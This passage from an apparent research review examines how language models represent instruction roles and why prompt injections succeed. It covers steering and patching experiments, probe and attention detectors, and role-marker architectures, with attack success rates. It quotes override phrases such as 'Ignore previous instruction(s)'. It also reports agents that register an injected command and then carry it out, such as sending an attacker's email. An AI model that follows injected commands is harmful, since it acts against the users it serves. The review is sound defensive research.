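|---|---|---|---|
| System over user | 6.5 | 25.6 | 10.9 |
| Majority over minority | 71.0 | 16.4 | 71.7 |

Opposite signs mean that one demand raised the word's logit and the other lowered it. Zeng interprets this as the model detecting a conflict. By this measure, the model detected conflicts between system and user more often but rarely resolved them in the system's favor.

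The last column shows how often the demand with priority pushed harder, whether toward or against the predicted word, because dividing by the sum can reverse the signs. For example, if C_A is −3 and C_B is 1, then S_A is 1.5 and S_B is −0.5. This would count as a win for the system, although its demand pushed against the predicted word. The method also leaves out indirect effects, such as information that passes through other tokens first.

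Zeng steered the model by taking the average vector in conflicts between a majority and a minority, subtracting the average in conflicts between system and user, and adding the result at layer 12. The model shifted toward the same demand whether it came from the system or the user, whereas a direction that carried deference to the system should have shifted it toward whatever the system demanded. Replies became shorter both when the system instruction was to use fewer than 5 words and when it was to use at least 30. In another test, the system instruction was to use the word "like" at least 10 times, and the user instruction was to use it less than twice. Increasing the steering strength from 2 to 8 raised the count from 4 to 20. When the instructions were swapped, the reply at strength 8 contained "like" 339 times, even though the system instruction was now to use it less than twice.

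Zeng concludes that the direction strengthens instruction-following regardless of who gives the instruction, but the examples support only the narrower claim that it pushes replies toward a particular form. A reply that repeats "like" 339 times may not show instruction-following at all, and at high strengths the model wrote sentences such as "I is a fascinating city known at the West." The quality check that Balp-Straffon and colleagues later used would probably have excluded some of these replies. A random direction of the same magnitude also shortened replies in one arrangement.

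### Replacing the marker itself

The experiments described so far changed a direction that researchers had inferred from examples. ASIDE makes this inference unnecessary because its marker is a known rotation of each data token's embedding. Zverev and colleagues tested their fine-tuned ASIDE model on 1,000 SEP items with an unrelated command in the data. They then repeated the test but left the command's tokens unrotated, as if the software had labeled them as instructions. The model carried out the command almost twice as often.

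This is the most direct of these tests of an input marker. The words, their order, the role tags, the model's weights and the embeddings of all other tokens were the same in both runs, so the change in the command's embeddings must have caused the difference in behavior. The marker doesn't have to survive through the layers as a readable role label to have this effect. An early layer could use the rotation to classify the command as a question to answer, and later layers could rely on that classification alone. Overwriting the command's vectors at successive layers, instead of its embeddings, would help show where the model uses the marker.

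The test also created an input unlike those in training, where all the content tokens in the data field were rotated. The model may have obeyed the unrotated command partly because it stood out from the rotated text around it. Researchers could check this by giving the command a third, unfamiliar rotation. If obedience rose just as much, the contrast with the surrounding text would be the better explanation. Since this model learned what rotated vectors mean from the start of its fine-tuning, the result doesn't show that ordinary chat models use their tags in a similar way.

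Evidence on ordinary templates is less specific. *As a Language Model* (2026) compared models' replies to questions about themselves with and without the chat template. With the template, the models more often used a disclaiming voice ("As a language model..."). Without it, adding a single direction to each generated token restored that voice to at least its usual level in all three models tested. A single direction can therefore reproduce one effect of the template, but this doesn't establish that the template works through the same direction. The comparison also removed the whole template instead of exchanging one role for another.

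### Limits of patching

A patch can replace a whole layer, an attention head or a single neuron. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats all of these as replacing the part of a vector that lies in some set of directions. Replacing only part of a vector may create a combination of values that neither run produced, which may make the model behave in a way it never does in normal use.

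Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is −2 in the recipient run and 2 in the donor run, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in both runs, but a later layer adds it to the output. Let the direction d give both numbers equal weight.

| What the patch copies from the donor | Patched vector | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The part along d | (0, 2) | +2 |
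| The rest | (0, −2) | −2 |

The partial patch changes the output by activating a pathway that was idle in both runs. A researcher who tested only d would wrongly conclude that the model uses the difference between the runs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports in a review that Makelov and colleagues showed that patches can succeed through such idle pathways, but that other researchers dispute how common this is. Later work found that patched vectors often differ from those a model normally produces, though the difference is not always harmful.

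Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this into a check. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole vector, just as +2 and −2 add up to 0 in this example. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. Methods that train a direction to produce the largest effect tend to find such parts. In a small Qwen model given film reviews, swapping a trained direction just before the output had three times the effect of swapping the entire input. In their tests across models, most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the full effect instead of exceeding it.

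The role direction of Yu and colleagues passes this check. At layer 18, patching the direction shifted the logit difference by 28.5, and patching the rest of the vector shifted it by 5.2. The sum, 33.7, is close to the 34.4 from patching the whole vector. The effect is not exaggerated, but the experiment still has a problem with what the direction represents. Steering has no comparable check because no donor run limits the size of the change. The main safeguards for steering are comparisons with random directions and tests of ordinary performance.

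Patching also needs controls for position. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) patches the few words that differ between two instructions and, as a control, words at matched positions that are identical in both prompts. If patching the identical words also flips the answer, the effect doesn't depend on the meaning of the instruction. A study of role markers could patch the role's name in the opening tag and, as a control, words in the message that are the same in both prompts.

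Patching one place at a time has another limit, which matters when tag and wording conflict. The effect of a tag may depend on how the message sounds, and separate patches can't generally reveal this. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose measuring all four combinations. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference after changes u and v at two places, with 0 for no change. The interaction is

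T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

For example, suppose the logit difference in favor of obeying an injected command starts at −4. Patching the tag's vector raises it to −3, patching the vectors that carry the wording raises it to −1, and patching both raises it to +5. The separate patches add 1 and 3, so patching both would give 0 if the effects were additive. T is 5 − (−3) − (−1) + (−4) = 5, so the interaction accounts for most of the combined shift of 9. Someone who patched only the tag would have seen a shift of 1 and concluded that the tag hardly mattered.

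To measure Y(u, 0), researchers must hold the second place at its original value, because changing the tag would otherwise alter the later vectors too. Kadu and colleagues ran this test on a well-studied group of attention heads in GPT-2 small that completes sentences with the right person's name. The interaction was typically 2.6 percent of the size of one head's effect, so patching each place separately would have given nearly the right answer. The interaction may not be this small for role tags, since the behavioral and probing results suggest that models use the tag together with wording and position.

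## Whether internal readings predict successful injections

Researchers can also study why injections succeed by reading the model's internal vectors without changing them. They take a reading after the model has processed the prompt but before it replies, then check whether the readings differ between attacks the model followed and attacks it resisted.

Such a reading may track any of three events: the attacker's command is *present* in an email, the model *registers* the command, or the model *follows* it. The model registers a command if its internal vectors or written reasoning mark it as suspicious or out of place. One event can occur without the others, since a model may register a command to forward files and still forward them. If injections succeed because role markers fail, the relevant readings are the ones that track whether the model follows the command.

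### Detecting that an injection is present

*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) introduced TaskTracker, an early detector. It records the last token's vector after the model has read only the user's request and again after the model has also read the external text, then takes the difference. Linear probes trained on this difference separated clean text from text containing an injected task, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all six models tested.

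In one test on the model Phi-3 3.8B, the poisoned text told the model to answer a question, while the clean text mentioned the same question in passing, after a phrase such as "you may be wondering". The AUROC was 0.577 at layer 7 and 0.997 at layer 23, so the deeper layers distinguished a request from a passing mention. But Abdelnabi and colleagues also measured how far the external text had moved the vectors, and the distances were similar whether or not the model carried out the injected task, so they indicated whether an injection was present but not whether it succeeded.

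*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checks the external text without the user's task. It trains a linear probe on the last token's vector, using 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an inserted instruction. In tests on other datasets, the probe missed 1.4 percent of injections and falsely flagged 0.5 percent of clean texts. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may also flag harmless instructions, because it detects whether a text contains an instruction. The external text goes in the user message, so the role tag can't help the probe identify it as untrusted.

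Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes on multi-step agents. They count a step as *exposed* if the latest tool result contains an injected command, whatever the model does next. They tested the probes on eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, using tasks, attacks and system prompts absent from the probes' training. The probe at each model's best layer reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979, though choosing that layer on the test data inflates the scores slightly.

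Exposure was also readable in two base models, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945, when plain-text labels replaced the role tags, so the signal doesn't require those tags. But Zou and colleagues found no layer that worked well in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The result may therefore depend on the model or the kind of text.

### Attention that moves to the injected command

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, read the attention weights of the prompt's last token instead. During an attack, some heads moved their attention from the user's instruction to the injected one, which they call the distraction effect. Their published code measures it for each head as

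focus = (attention to the instruction) / (attention to the instruction + attention to the data).

If a head gives the instruction 0.3 of its attention and the data 0.1, its focus is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. If an injected command reverses the two weights, its focus falls to 0.25. The ratio leaves out attention sinks such as the first token, which belong to neither the instruction nor the data.

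To find the heads that shift most reliably, Hung and colleagues used 30 harmless sentences and the same sentences with a simple "Ignore previous instruction" attack added. They kept a head if

μ_clean − 4σ_clean > μ_attack + 4σ_attack,

where μ is the head's average focus and σ its standard deviation. A head with averages of 0.8 and 0.3 and standard deviations of 0.05 qualifies, because 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 is greater than 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, only about 0.3 percent of heads qualified. Attention Tracker averages the focus of these heads and flags the prompt as an attack if the average is low.

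Its AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 on two collections of short prompts. The kinds of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the instruction, an early sign that this reading might predict success. Four of the five models received the instruction in the system message and the data in the user message. Gemma-2-9B received both in the user message, and the AUROC was still 0.99, so the shift in attention doesn't depend on a difference in role tags.

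The method works much less well on long agent prompts. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026), a study sponsored by the security company HiddenLayer, reports an average AUROC of 0.97 on short prompts but only 0.57 on AgentDojo. In one small Qwen model, 41.7 percent of heads moved their attention toward the user's instruction when AgentDojo prompts contained an attack, the opposite of the distraction effect. A classifier that used every head and was trained on AgentDojo examples reached 0.94. The study had only 51 AgentDojo samples, but Zou and colleagues saw a similar weakness in two collections of long, clean texts, with Attention Tracker raising false alarms on 98 percent of the texts in one and 99 percent in the other.

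### Five methods on the same prompts

Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, tested whether such readings track an injection's presence or its success. They ran five methods on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts per model. Every prompt had the same layout, with a trusted task and external content in one user message. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the attacker had asked. Qwen followed 800 attacks and Gemma followed 569.

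The comparison also included a role probe like those of Ye and colleagues, which measured the Systemness of the external content, alongside Attention Tracker, PIShield and the exposure probe. The fifth method, Anthropic's J-lens, translates internal vectors into words the model might go on to use, such as "injection" or "fake". The tested version also used the first 20 tokens of the reply, so it was not purely a prediction. The table shows each method's AUROC for separating each group of attacks from the same harmless prompts.

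| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

In both models, Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and the role probe detected successful attacks better than failed ones, while PIShield and J-lens detected failed attacks better. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy to detect but also easy for the model to reject, whereas a subtler one may influence the reply without looking much like an attack. They argue that Attention Tracker does well on successful attacks because a model has to draw on the injected text to follow it.

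The exposure probe's result shows that what a method is trained to detect doesn't determine what it tracks. Like PIShield, the probe was trained only to detect whether an injection was present, but it responded more strongly to successful attacks.

The choice of attacks may have affected these results. To make the test harder, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded. These ended with an added directive, such as "Treat the instruction in the external record as the controlling request." They make up 234 of Gemma's 569 successful attacks (41 percent), so a method could have scored well on Gemma partly by detecting the directive. On Qwen they make up only 53 of 800, and Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was just as large there, so the directive can't be the main explanation for its result. The exposure probe's advantage was much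 smaller on Qwen (0.061) than on Gemma (0.239), so the directive could explain more of that probe's result.

The methods also differed from their original versions. PIShield received the whole prompt instead of only the external text, and the exposure probe had been trained on multi-step AgentDojo runs. The table's ranking might therefore change if each method were used as its designers intended.

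### Separating successful attacks from failed ones

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, compared successful and failed attacks directly, rather than comparing each group with harmless prompts. They computed the same attention ratio as Attention Tracker for every head. Using these ratios, they trained one probe to distinguish attacks from clean prompts and another, trained only on attacks, to predict whether the model would follow them.

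Across six models and four tasks, the presence probe detected attacks with an AUROC of 1.000. But its AUROC for predicting which attacks would succeed was 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the probe trained on success. The two probes relied on largely different heads. In Qwen3-8B, the presence probe used about 10 heads per task and the success probe typically used 100 to 300. In the one Mistral model whose heads were mapped, the presence heads were mostly in early layers and the success heads mostly in middle and deep ones.

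The success probe's task may have been easier than this suggests. The developer's instructions ranged from a bare request to versions with explicit safety rules, and the strongest versions made many attacks fail. On one task, none of 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded against the two strongest versions, so a probe could have predicted those failures just by recognizing the instructions. Against the weakest version alone, 178 of 500 attacks succeeded. The two probes together caught 170 of them and wrongly flagged about 40 of the 322 that failed. The success probe had therefore learned more than the strength of the instructions, though it may have been recognizing which kinds of attack usually work.

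### Recognizing an attack and following it anyway

Dong and colleagues also found that an attack's final success is harder to predict than exposure. In Qwen3-8B, probes for exposure reached AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976 on four sets of new examples, while probes trained to predict final success reached 0.825 to 0.891. One reason is that final success can depend on later steps.

They then examined 634 steps in which Qwen3-8B had just received an injection and the probe had detected it. The steps came from the settings where attacks on this model were hardest to resist. Another language model read the reasoning and action at each step and sorted the steps into three groups.

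| Reasoning and action | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the risk but takes no effective defensive action | 298 | 47.0% |
| Doesn't mention the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Decides to resist and acts safely | 140 | 22.1% |

The 47.0 percent is not an attack success rate, because many attacks failed even though the model hadn't clearly resisted them at an earlier step. Dong and colleagues report that a safe step predicted the attack's eventual failure with 92.9 percent precision and 47.8 percent recall. These figures imply that the attack failed in 272 of the 634 cases, and that 142 of those failures followed a step without an effective defense.

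Dong and colleagues narrowed the gap between recognizing an injection and resisting it by adding a short statement to the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe detected an injection. The statement said that the model had just seen untrusted tool content and must not carry out tasks from it. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this lowered the attack success rate of Qwen3-8B from 47.2 to 2.9 percent. Adding the statement at every step lowered it to 3.6 percent, so the statement accounted for most of the reduction. The probe mainly limited the harm to ordinary tasks, where the model succeeded 69.1 percent of the time with the probe and 54.3 percent with the statement at every step.

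In most cases, Qwen3-8B could evidently use the statement to tell the injected task from the user's request. It may have relied on the role tags, the wording or the order of the text. In some of the remaining failures, it reasoned correctly and then took the wrong action. When asked to recommend a restaurant in Paris, it identified the user's task, listed the relevant facts and chose a restaurant, but then sent the email the attacker wanted.

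### From prediction to cause

A reading taken before the reply can still result from a decision the model has already made. Early layers might select the injected command as the task, and later heads might then attend to it for details. In that case, Attention Tracker would predict success well even though attention shifted only after the decision. Russinovich's "prohibition" direction shows that this concern is realistic, since it separated attacks cleanly but had almost no effect when used for steering.

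As with Userness, the wording of an attack can separately affect its Systemness and its success. Suppose 100 forceful commands succeed 60 percent of the time and 100 mild ones succeed 10 percent of the time, whatever their Systemness. If 80 of the forceful commands and 20 of the mild ones have high Systemness, the high group contains 48 + 2 = 50 successes and the low group 12 + 8 = 20. Each group has 100 commands, so success is 2.5 times as common with high Systemness, although Systemness has no influence on it.

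Gupta and Tembey's results can't show that a role tag lost its influence, because only the labels "Task:" and "External content:" distinguished the attacker's text from the user's task. The role probe bears most directly on role tags, because it was trained on text in which only the tag varied. Its scores suggest that the attacks a model follows resemble system text internally. Similarly, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often as Userness rose. But Systemness also depends strongly on position, at least in gpt-oss-20b, and Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that differences in length may have affected their scores.

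An attack can also succeed without producing a high probe score. When Qin and colleagues optimized attacks to evade their success probe, 45 of 50 succeeded, and the defense missed 12 of those 45.

Readings of this kind are more useful for testing whether models follow injections because they fail to register them. If that were the usual reason, successful attacks should be hard to detect internally, but the exposure probe for Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.999 on attacks that another model had rewritten until they succeeded. The probe could have responded to the text's wording, so this result doesn't show that the model had identified the text's source. But in the steps where Qwen3-8B mentioned the risk and still didn't defend against it, a clearer role marker might not have helped unless it also changed how the model acted on what it had recognized.

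## Training experiments that change where the marker enters

If a role marker fades because it enters only at the input, adding it again at every layer should make the model obey fewer injected commands. Kariyappa and Suh tested this prediction by training the same models with delimiters, with segment embeddings (ISE) and with a role vector at every layer (AIR). Other researchers have changed the marker's form but still added it only once, or have built it into every layer's attention. These comparisons can show that one design resists attacks better than another, but less fading of the marker is only one possible reason.

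### A role vector at every layer

Kariyappa and Suh started with the base versions of three models and gave every version the same two rounds of training. The first round used about 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, without attacks, to teach the models to follow instructions. The second used either supervised or preference training to teach them to ignore commands in the data. In supervised training, half of the examples with a data field contained an injected command, and the model learned to still answer the original instruction. In preference training, each example paired an answer to the original instruction with an answer to the injected command, and the model learned to make the first more probable.

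The main test was a gradient-based attack that optimized a 100-token prefix to make the model output "hacked!" on 208 prompts. Without the second round of training, the attack succeeded 77.5 percent of the time on the smallest model and 99.5 percent on the other two. The table shows the success rates after that training.

| Model | Second round | Delimiters | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Supervised | 38 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
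| Qwen-2.5-7B | Supervised | 88 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 77 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Preference | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Preference | 32 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference | 13 | 4 | 2.8 |

AIR had the lowest rate in all six comparisons. Kariyappa and Suh report that it improved on the next best marker by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2, but for the preference-trained Llama-3.1-8B the factor was only 1.4 (2.8 against 4 percent). They also report a steady improvement from delimiters, which mark only the boundaries, to ISE, which marks every token, to AIR, which marks every token at every layer. But in the smallest model, ISE did worse than delimiters after both kinds of training.

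The rates are based on the probability that the model assigned to "hacked!", not on a count of replies that contained it. The attack ran for at most 50 steps against the supervised models and 200 against the preference-trained ones. A low rate therefore shows that the attack made little progress within those steps, and a longer attack might have done better.

Handwritten attacks, such as "Ignore previous instructions" or a fake answer followed by a new command, succeeded at most 1 percent of the time with any of the three markers. This is weak evidence about the markers, since the same attacks had succeeded at most 3.8 percent of the time before the second round.

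AIR usually had little effect on the quality of ordinary answers. The largest loss was 4.2 percent, for Llama-3.1-8B after supervised training. AIR also gave every model its highest separation score, although two of the supervised models obeyed fewer test commands in the instructions with AIR.

### Other explanations for the gain

Kariyappa and Suh didn't measure whether the ISE signal fades across layers, for example by training probes to test whether it was harder to read at layer 25 than at layer 5. The closest evidence comes from the probes in the ASIDE study, where ISE's advantage over ordinary tags had disappeared by the later layers. But those models were trained without attacks, so the result may not carry over to the AIR study.

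**A stronger marker.** Adding a marker at every layer also makes it larger. If 32 layers each added the same vector and none removed it, the marker would end up 32 times as long as a single segment embedding. If the 32 vectors pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would still be about √32 ≈ 5.7 times as long as one of them. In the earlier example, where a marker of length 1 had to be read among updates of length 20, tripling the marker's length would raise the share of correctly classified tokens from 94.5 percent to nearly 100 percent. So even if dilution is the problem, a longer vector at the input might solve it without repetition.

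One training detail suggests that the size of the role vectors matters. Kariyappa and Suh initially filled them with random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02, which gives a vector of 4,096 numbers a length of about 1.3. This worked for the Llama models but not for Qwen, whose residual stream vectors are much longer. Making the initial numbers five times as large improved AIR's robustness on Qwen, and they used the same setting for ISE on that model.

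AIR may reduce successful attacks because it has more capacity than ISE. It has 33 times as many marker parameters in Llama-3.1-8B, and although the total is still tiny, each layer's vector can have a different effect. A vector added to data tokens at layer 15 could act like the steering directions in the previous experiments and push those tokens away from whatever later layers treat as a command. That would reduce successful attacks even if the ISE label were still perfectly readable at layer 15.

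Training may find useful values more easily for AIR's later vectors than for ISE vectors, because it adjusts each vector according to its effect on the output. An ISE vector's effect has to pass through all 32 layers, while the effect of AIR's later vectors passes through only a few.

A few variants of AIR would help separate these explanations. Repeating one learned vector at all layers would give the model no more marker parameters than ISE has. Adding a vector only at layer 16 would test whether late entry helps without repetition, and adding a vector with a larger norm at the input would test whether a stronger marker helps. Probes trained on each version could then show whether the versions that resist attacks best are also the ones where the role stays readable.

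Li (2026), in *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers*, controlled for capacity in a related design. Li added attention blocks that gave every token direct access to the text of the system prompt, and kept the original model's weights fixed. Of ten placements tested in a 28-layer Qwen model, a few blocks in late layers generally worked best for their size. Placing blocks in early layers or in many layers did badly on several tests.

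Li then added late blocks to Llama-3.1-8B and compared them with add-on networks of the same size that had no special access to the system prompt. On SysBench, which tests whether a model keeps to system instructions over several turns, the version with late blocks scored 58.6 percent and the version with the plain add-on scored 42.3 percent. The number of parameters can't explain that gap, but the original model scored slightly higher than the late-block version, at 60.8 percent. The late blocks gave no protection against commands in tool output, which succeeded 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 71.6 percent for the plain add-on and 82.0 percent for the original model. Each version came from a single training run. The blocks also supplied the system prompt's content instead of a role label, so the experiment bears only indirectly on fading.

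### Rotation without safety training

ASIDE adds its marker only at the input, by rotating the embeddings of data tokens, yet it improved separation in all six models that Zverev and colleagues trained. The training set had 51,800 ordinary instruction examples and no attacks, so any gain in robustness had to come from the change in architecture and how the models learned to use it.

ASIDE raised the separation score above that of the ordinary version from the probing experiments, by 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). ISE gave no consistent gain. On Qwen3 8B, for example, the ordinary version scored 45.3 percent, ISE 34.7 and ASIDE 71.4.

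The largest gain in separation score, Mistral's, is less impressive than it looks because the score ignores test commands that a model doesn't obey when they are in the instructions. The ASIDE version of Mistral obeyed only 25.3 percent of the commands placed there, compared with 45.0 percent for the ordinary version. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure fell from 70.3 to 63.0 percent. For every model, GPT-4 rated the ASIDE version's general answer quality within three points of the ordinary version's.

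Zverev and colleagues also ran eight sets of attacks. The table averages their published success rates over the six models, rounded to whole percentages.

| Attack | Ordinary | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA-text: commands in emails, web pages, tables and articles | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| BIPIA-code: commands in material for programming questions | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| StruQ: command at the end of the data | 46 | 46 | 28 |
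| StruQ: command at the start and end of the data | 45 | 51 | 36 |
| Tensor Trust: user tries to gain access | 45 | 47 | 37 |
| Gandalf: user tries to extract a password | 56 | 53 | 47 |
| Purple: user tries to elicit a forbidden word | 73 | 75 | 70 |
| RuLES: user tries to get a simple rule broken | 72 | 75 | 72 |

ASIDE helped most clearly on BIPIA-text, where every model improved and the average fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent. On StruQ with the command at both ends, nearly all the improvement came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. The other four models averaged 50 percent without ASIDE and 49 percent with it.

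The last four sets test direct injection. ASIDE lowered the attack success rate by about nine points on Tensor Trust and Gandalf, by less than three on Purple, and not at all on RuLES. Some of these attacks may not depend on confusing instructions with data. If the system message forbids the word "purple" and the user asks what red and blue make, a model can correctly classify the question as data and still give the forbidden answer.

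ASIDE's success weakens the simplest version of the fading hypothesis. Its marker enters only once, yet the probes still detected it in later layers, and it reduced successful attacks. So if ISE's marker fades, entering only at the input can't be the whole reason. The earlier test, in which Zverev and colleagues left injected commands unrotated, also showed that the marker itself affects behavior.

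### Conflicting results for segment embeddings

Wu and colleagues reported much better results for ISE when they introduced it. In their tests on Llama-3-8B, it improved average robustness by up to 18.7 points across injections, attempts to extract the system prompt, and harmful requests. It also raised the score for ordinary answers by up to 4.1 points. It did not help against jailbreaks that attackers had optimized. With or without ISE, the models replied safely to at most 4 percent of those requests.

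To test whether the trained models used the labels, they also gave the data the user's segment vector. Resistance to a simple injected command fell by 6 to 10 percentage points, so the models did use the labels. But two of the three models kept most of ISE's benefit. One of them resisted 64.4 percent of attacks without ISE, 82.2 percent with it, and 76.4 percent with it when the data was mislabeled. Those two models may have relied on the role tags, which still marked the text as data, or training with ISE may have changed them more generally.

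Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning*, tested ISE independently and extended it. Their method, CAHL, keeps ISE's fixed vector for each role and adds a second vector that depends on context. Before the first layer, one attention step summarizes each segment using only the tokens inside it, and another lets the segments exchange information. The input is then

input vector = token vector + segment vector + α × context vector,

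where the model learns α during training. CAHL increases the number of parameters by 1.67 percent, but like ISE it changes only the input.

All three groups used the same four handwritten StruQ attacks, which place a command to print "hacked" at the end of the data. The table shows their average success rate. "Tags" means the version with special delimiters or role tags and no segment embedding.

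| Study | Model | Attacks in training? | Tags | ISE | CAHL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | No | 49.4 | 33.7 | – |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | No | 50.7 | 33.4 | 26.3 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 15.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | No | 44.6 | 38.1 | 35.1 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen1.5-7B | No | 54.3 | 53.4 | 44.6 |
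| Zverev and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | No | 45.3 | 44.2 | – |
| Zverev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | No | 43.3 | 42.1 | – |
| Zverev and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | No | 44.3 | 45.7 | – |

Adversarial training can't fully explain why the AIR and ASIDE papers report different results for ISE. Kariyappa and Suh trained their models on attacks, which rewarded use of the segment vector, while Zverev and colleagues did not. But two other groups found large gains from ISE on Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B after training without attacks.

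The type of attack may account for some of the difference. In the AIR study, ISE's advantage over delimiters appeared only under the gradient-based attack, which the ASIDE study didn't use. Ma and colleagues ran a gradient-based attack on their Llama-3.1-8B models trained without attacks. It succeeded 79.3 percent of the time with delimiters, 38.5 percent with ISE and 37.0 percent with CAHL, so ISE again had a large advantage over delimiters, and CAHL's additional steps reduced the rate by only another 1.5 points.

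The initial size of the segment vectors could also matter, especially for Qwen. Kariyappa and Suh enlarged the initial vectors for that model, and ISE then did far better than delimiters. Ma and colleagues found a small gain on Qwen1.5-7B, as one would expect if the vectors were too small for the model. But the usual initial size worked on the Llama models in the AIR study, so it is a weaker explanation for ISE's poor results on Llama in the ASIDE study.

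The learning rate is another possible explanation. Wu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues used a fixed rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Zverev and colleagues tried rates from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ and kept the version that best predicted ordinary, attack-free answers. A low rate could leave the new vectors close to their starting values, and selecting on attack-free answers doesn't favor versions that learned to use those vectors. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

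Scoring by word search can also hide an effect. In another test, Ma and colleagues inserted a fake completed task and a command to print "Hacked" into tool results. For models trained without attacks, searching the final answers for the word gave attack success rates of 56.7 percent with delimiters and 57.5 percent with ISE. When the researchers read the 372 replies, they found the model with delimiters had fully carried out the command in 70 cases and the ISE model in 6. The ISE model more often treated the command as data, for example by quoting it in a report of a faulty tool result. The StruQ tests also search for a word, so they may count some quotations as successful attacks.

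How ISE interacts with tags is unclear too. In a larger set of 17 attacks, Wu and colleagues found that ISE lowered the average success rate from 75 to 49 percent when special delimiters separated the parts of the prompt, but had no effect when ordinary text separated them. Ma and colleagues found that ISE helped even with ordinary text, lowering the rate on the four StruQ attacks from 46.5 to 36.7 percent. According to Edelman and colleagues, the published tests of role embeddings leave out injections that spell out a template's special tokens in plain characters, so it isn't known whether a segment vector would outweigh that kind of forgery.

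### The comparison with position encoding

Kariyappa and Suh see a precedent for AIR in the encoding of word order, which moved from position vectors at the input, as in BERT and GPT-2, into the attention of every layer. Llama models use Rotary Position Embedding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair turns by θ per position, a query at position 12 turns by 12θ and a key at position 9 by 9θ. Their matching score depends on the difference, 3θ, so the same query and key would have the same score at positions 112 and 109.

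Position and role are alike in that software can assign both without looking at the words, and many layers may need both. If moving position information into every layer improved language models, it is reasonable to try the same with role information.

But RoPE's success is weak evidence that input markers fade. RoPE also gave attention the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions, which could explain its advantage even if the old position vectors had not faded. Roles have no comparable distance, and AIR's role vectors first appear in fine-tuning, whereas models train with position information from the start.

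The mechanisms also differ. RoPE changes how strongly tokens attend to each other and adds nothing to the residual stream, while AIR adds a vector to it. The position gap that Wang and colleagues put between system and user text is closer to RoPE. Llama-3 uses position numbers in every attention layer, so the gap affected all of them. It still barely improved resistance to hijacking attacks, so delivering a signal to every layer evidently doesn't ensure that the model will use it.

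Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, built a role marker that acts directly on attention. The software labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. Every attention head learns a gate between 0 and 1 for each pair of labels, such as a trusted token attending to an untrusted one. The gate multiplies the attention weight before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. For example, a head might give 40 percent of its attention to the user's request, 40 percent to an email and 20 percent to template tokens. If the gate for the email is 0.1 and the others are 1, the weights become 0.4, 0.04 and 0.2, and after rescaling the request gets 62.5 percent and the email about 6 percent. Other heads can keep their gates open, so the model can still read the email.

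They trained only the gates, which have 18,432 parameters in gpt-oss-20b and 46,080 in Llama-3.3-70B, following SecAlign's training recipe. They compared the gated models with versions defended by SecAlign itself, which relies on role tags and preference training. SecAlign adjusts 38 million parameters in gpt-oss-20b and 349 million in Llama-3.3-70B, where they used an existing model, Meta-SecAlign-70B. The researchers then trained another language model to write injections that worked against each version. The table shows the success rate of the strongest attacker.

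| Model | No added defense | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

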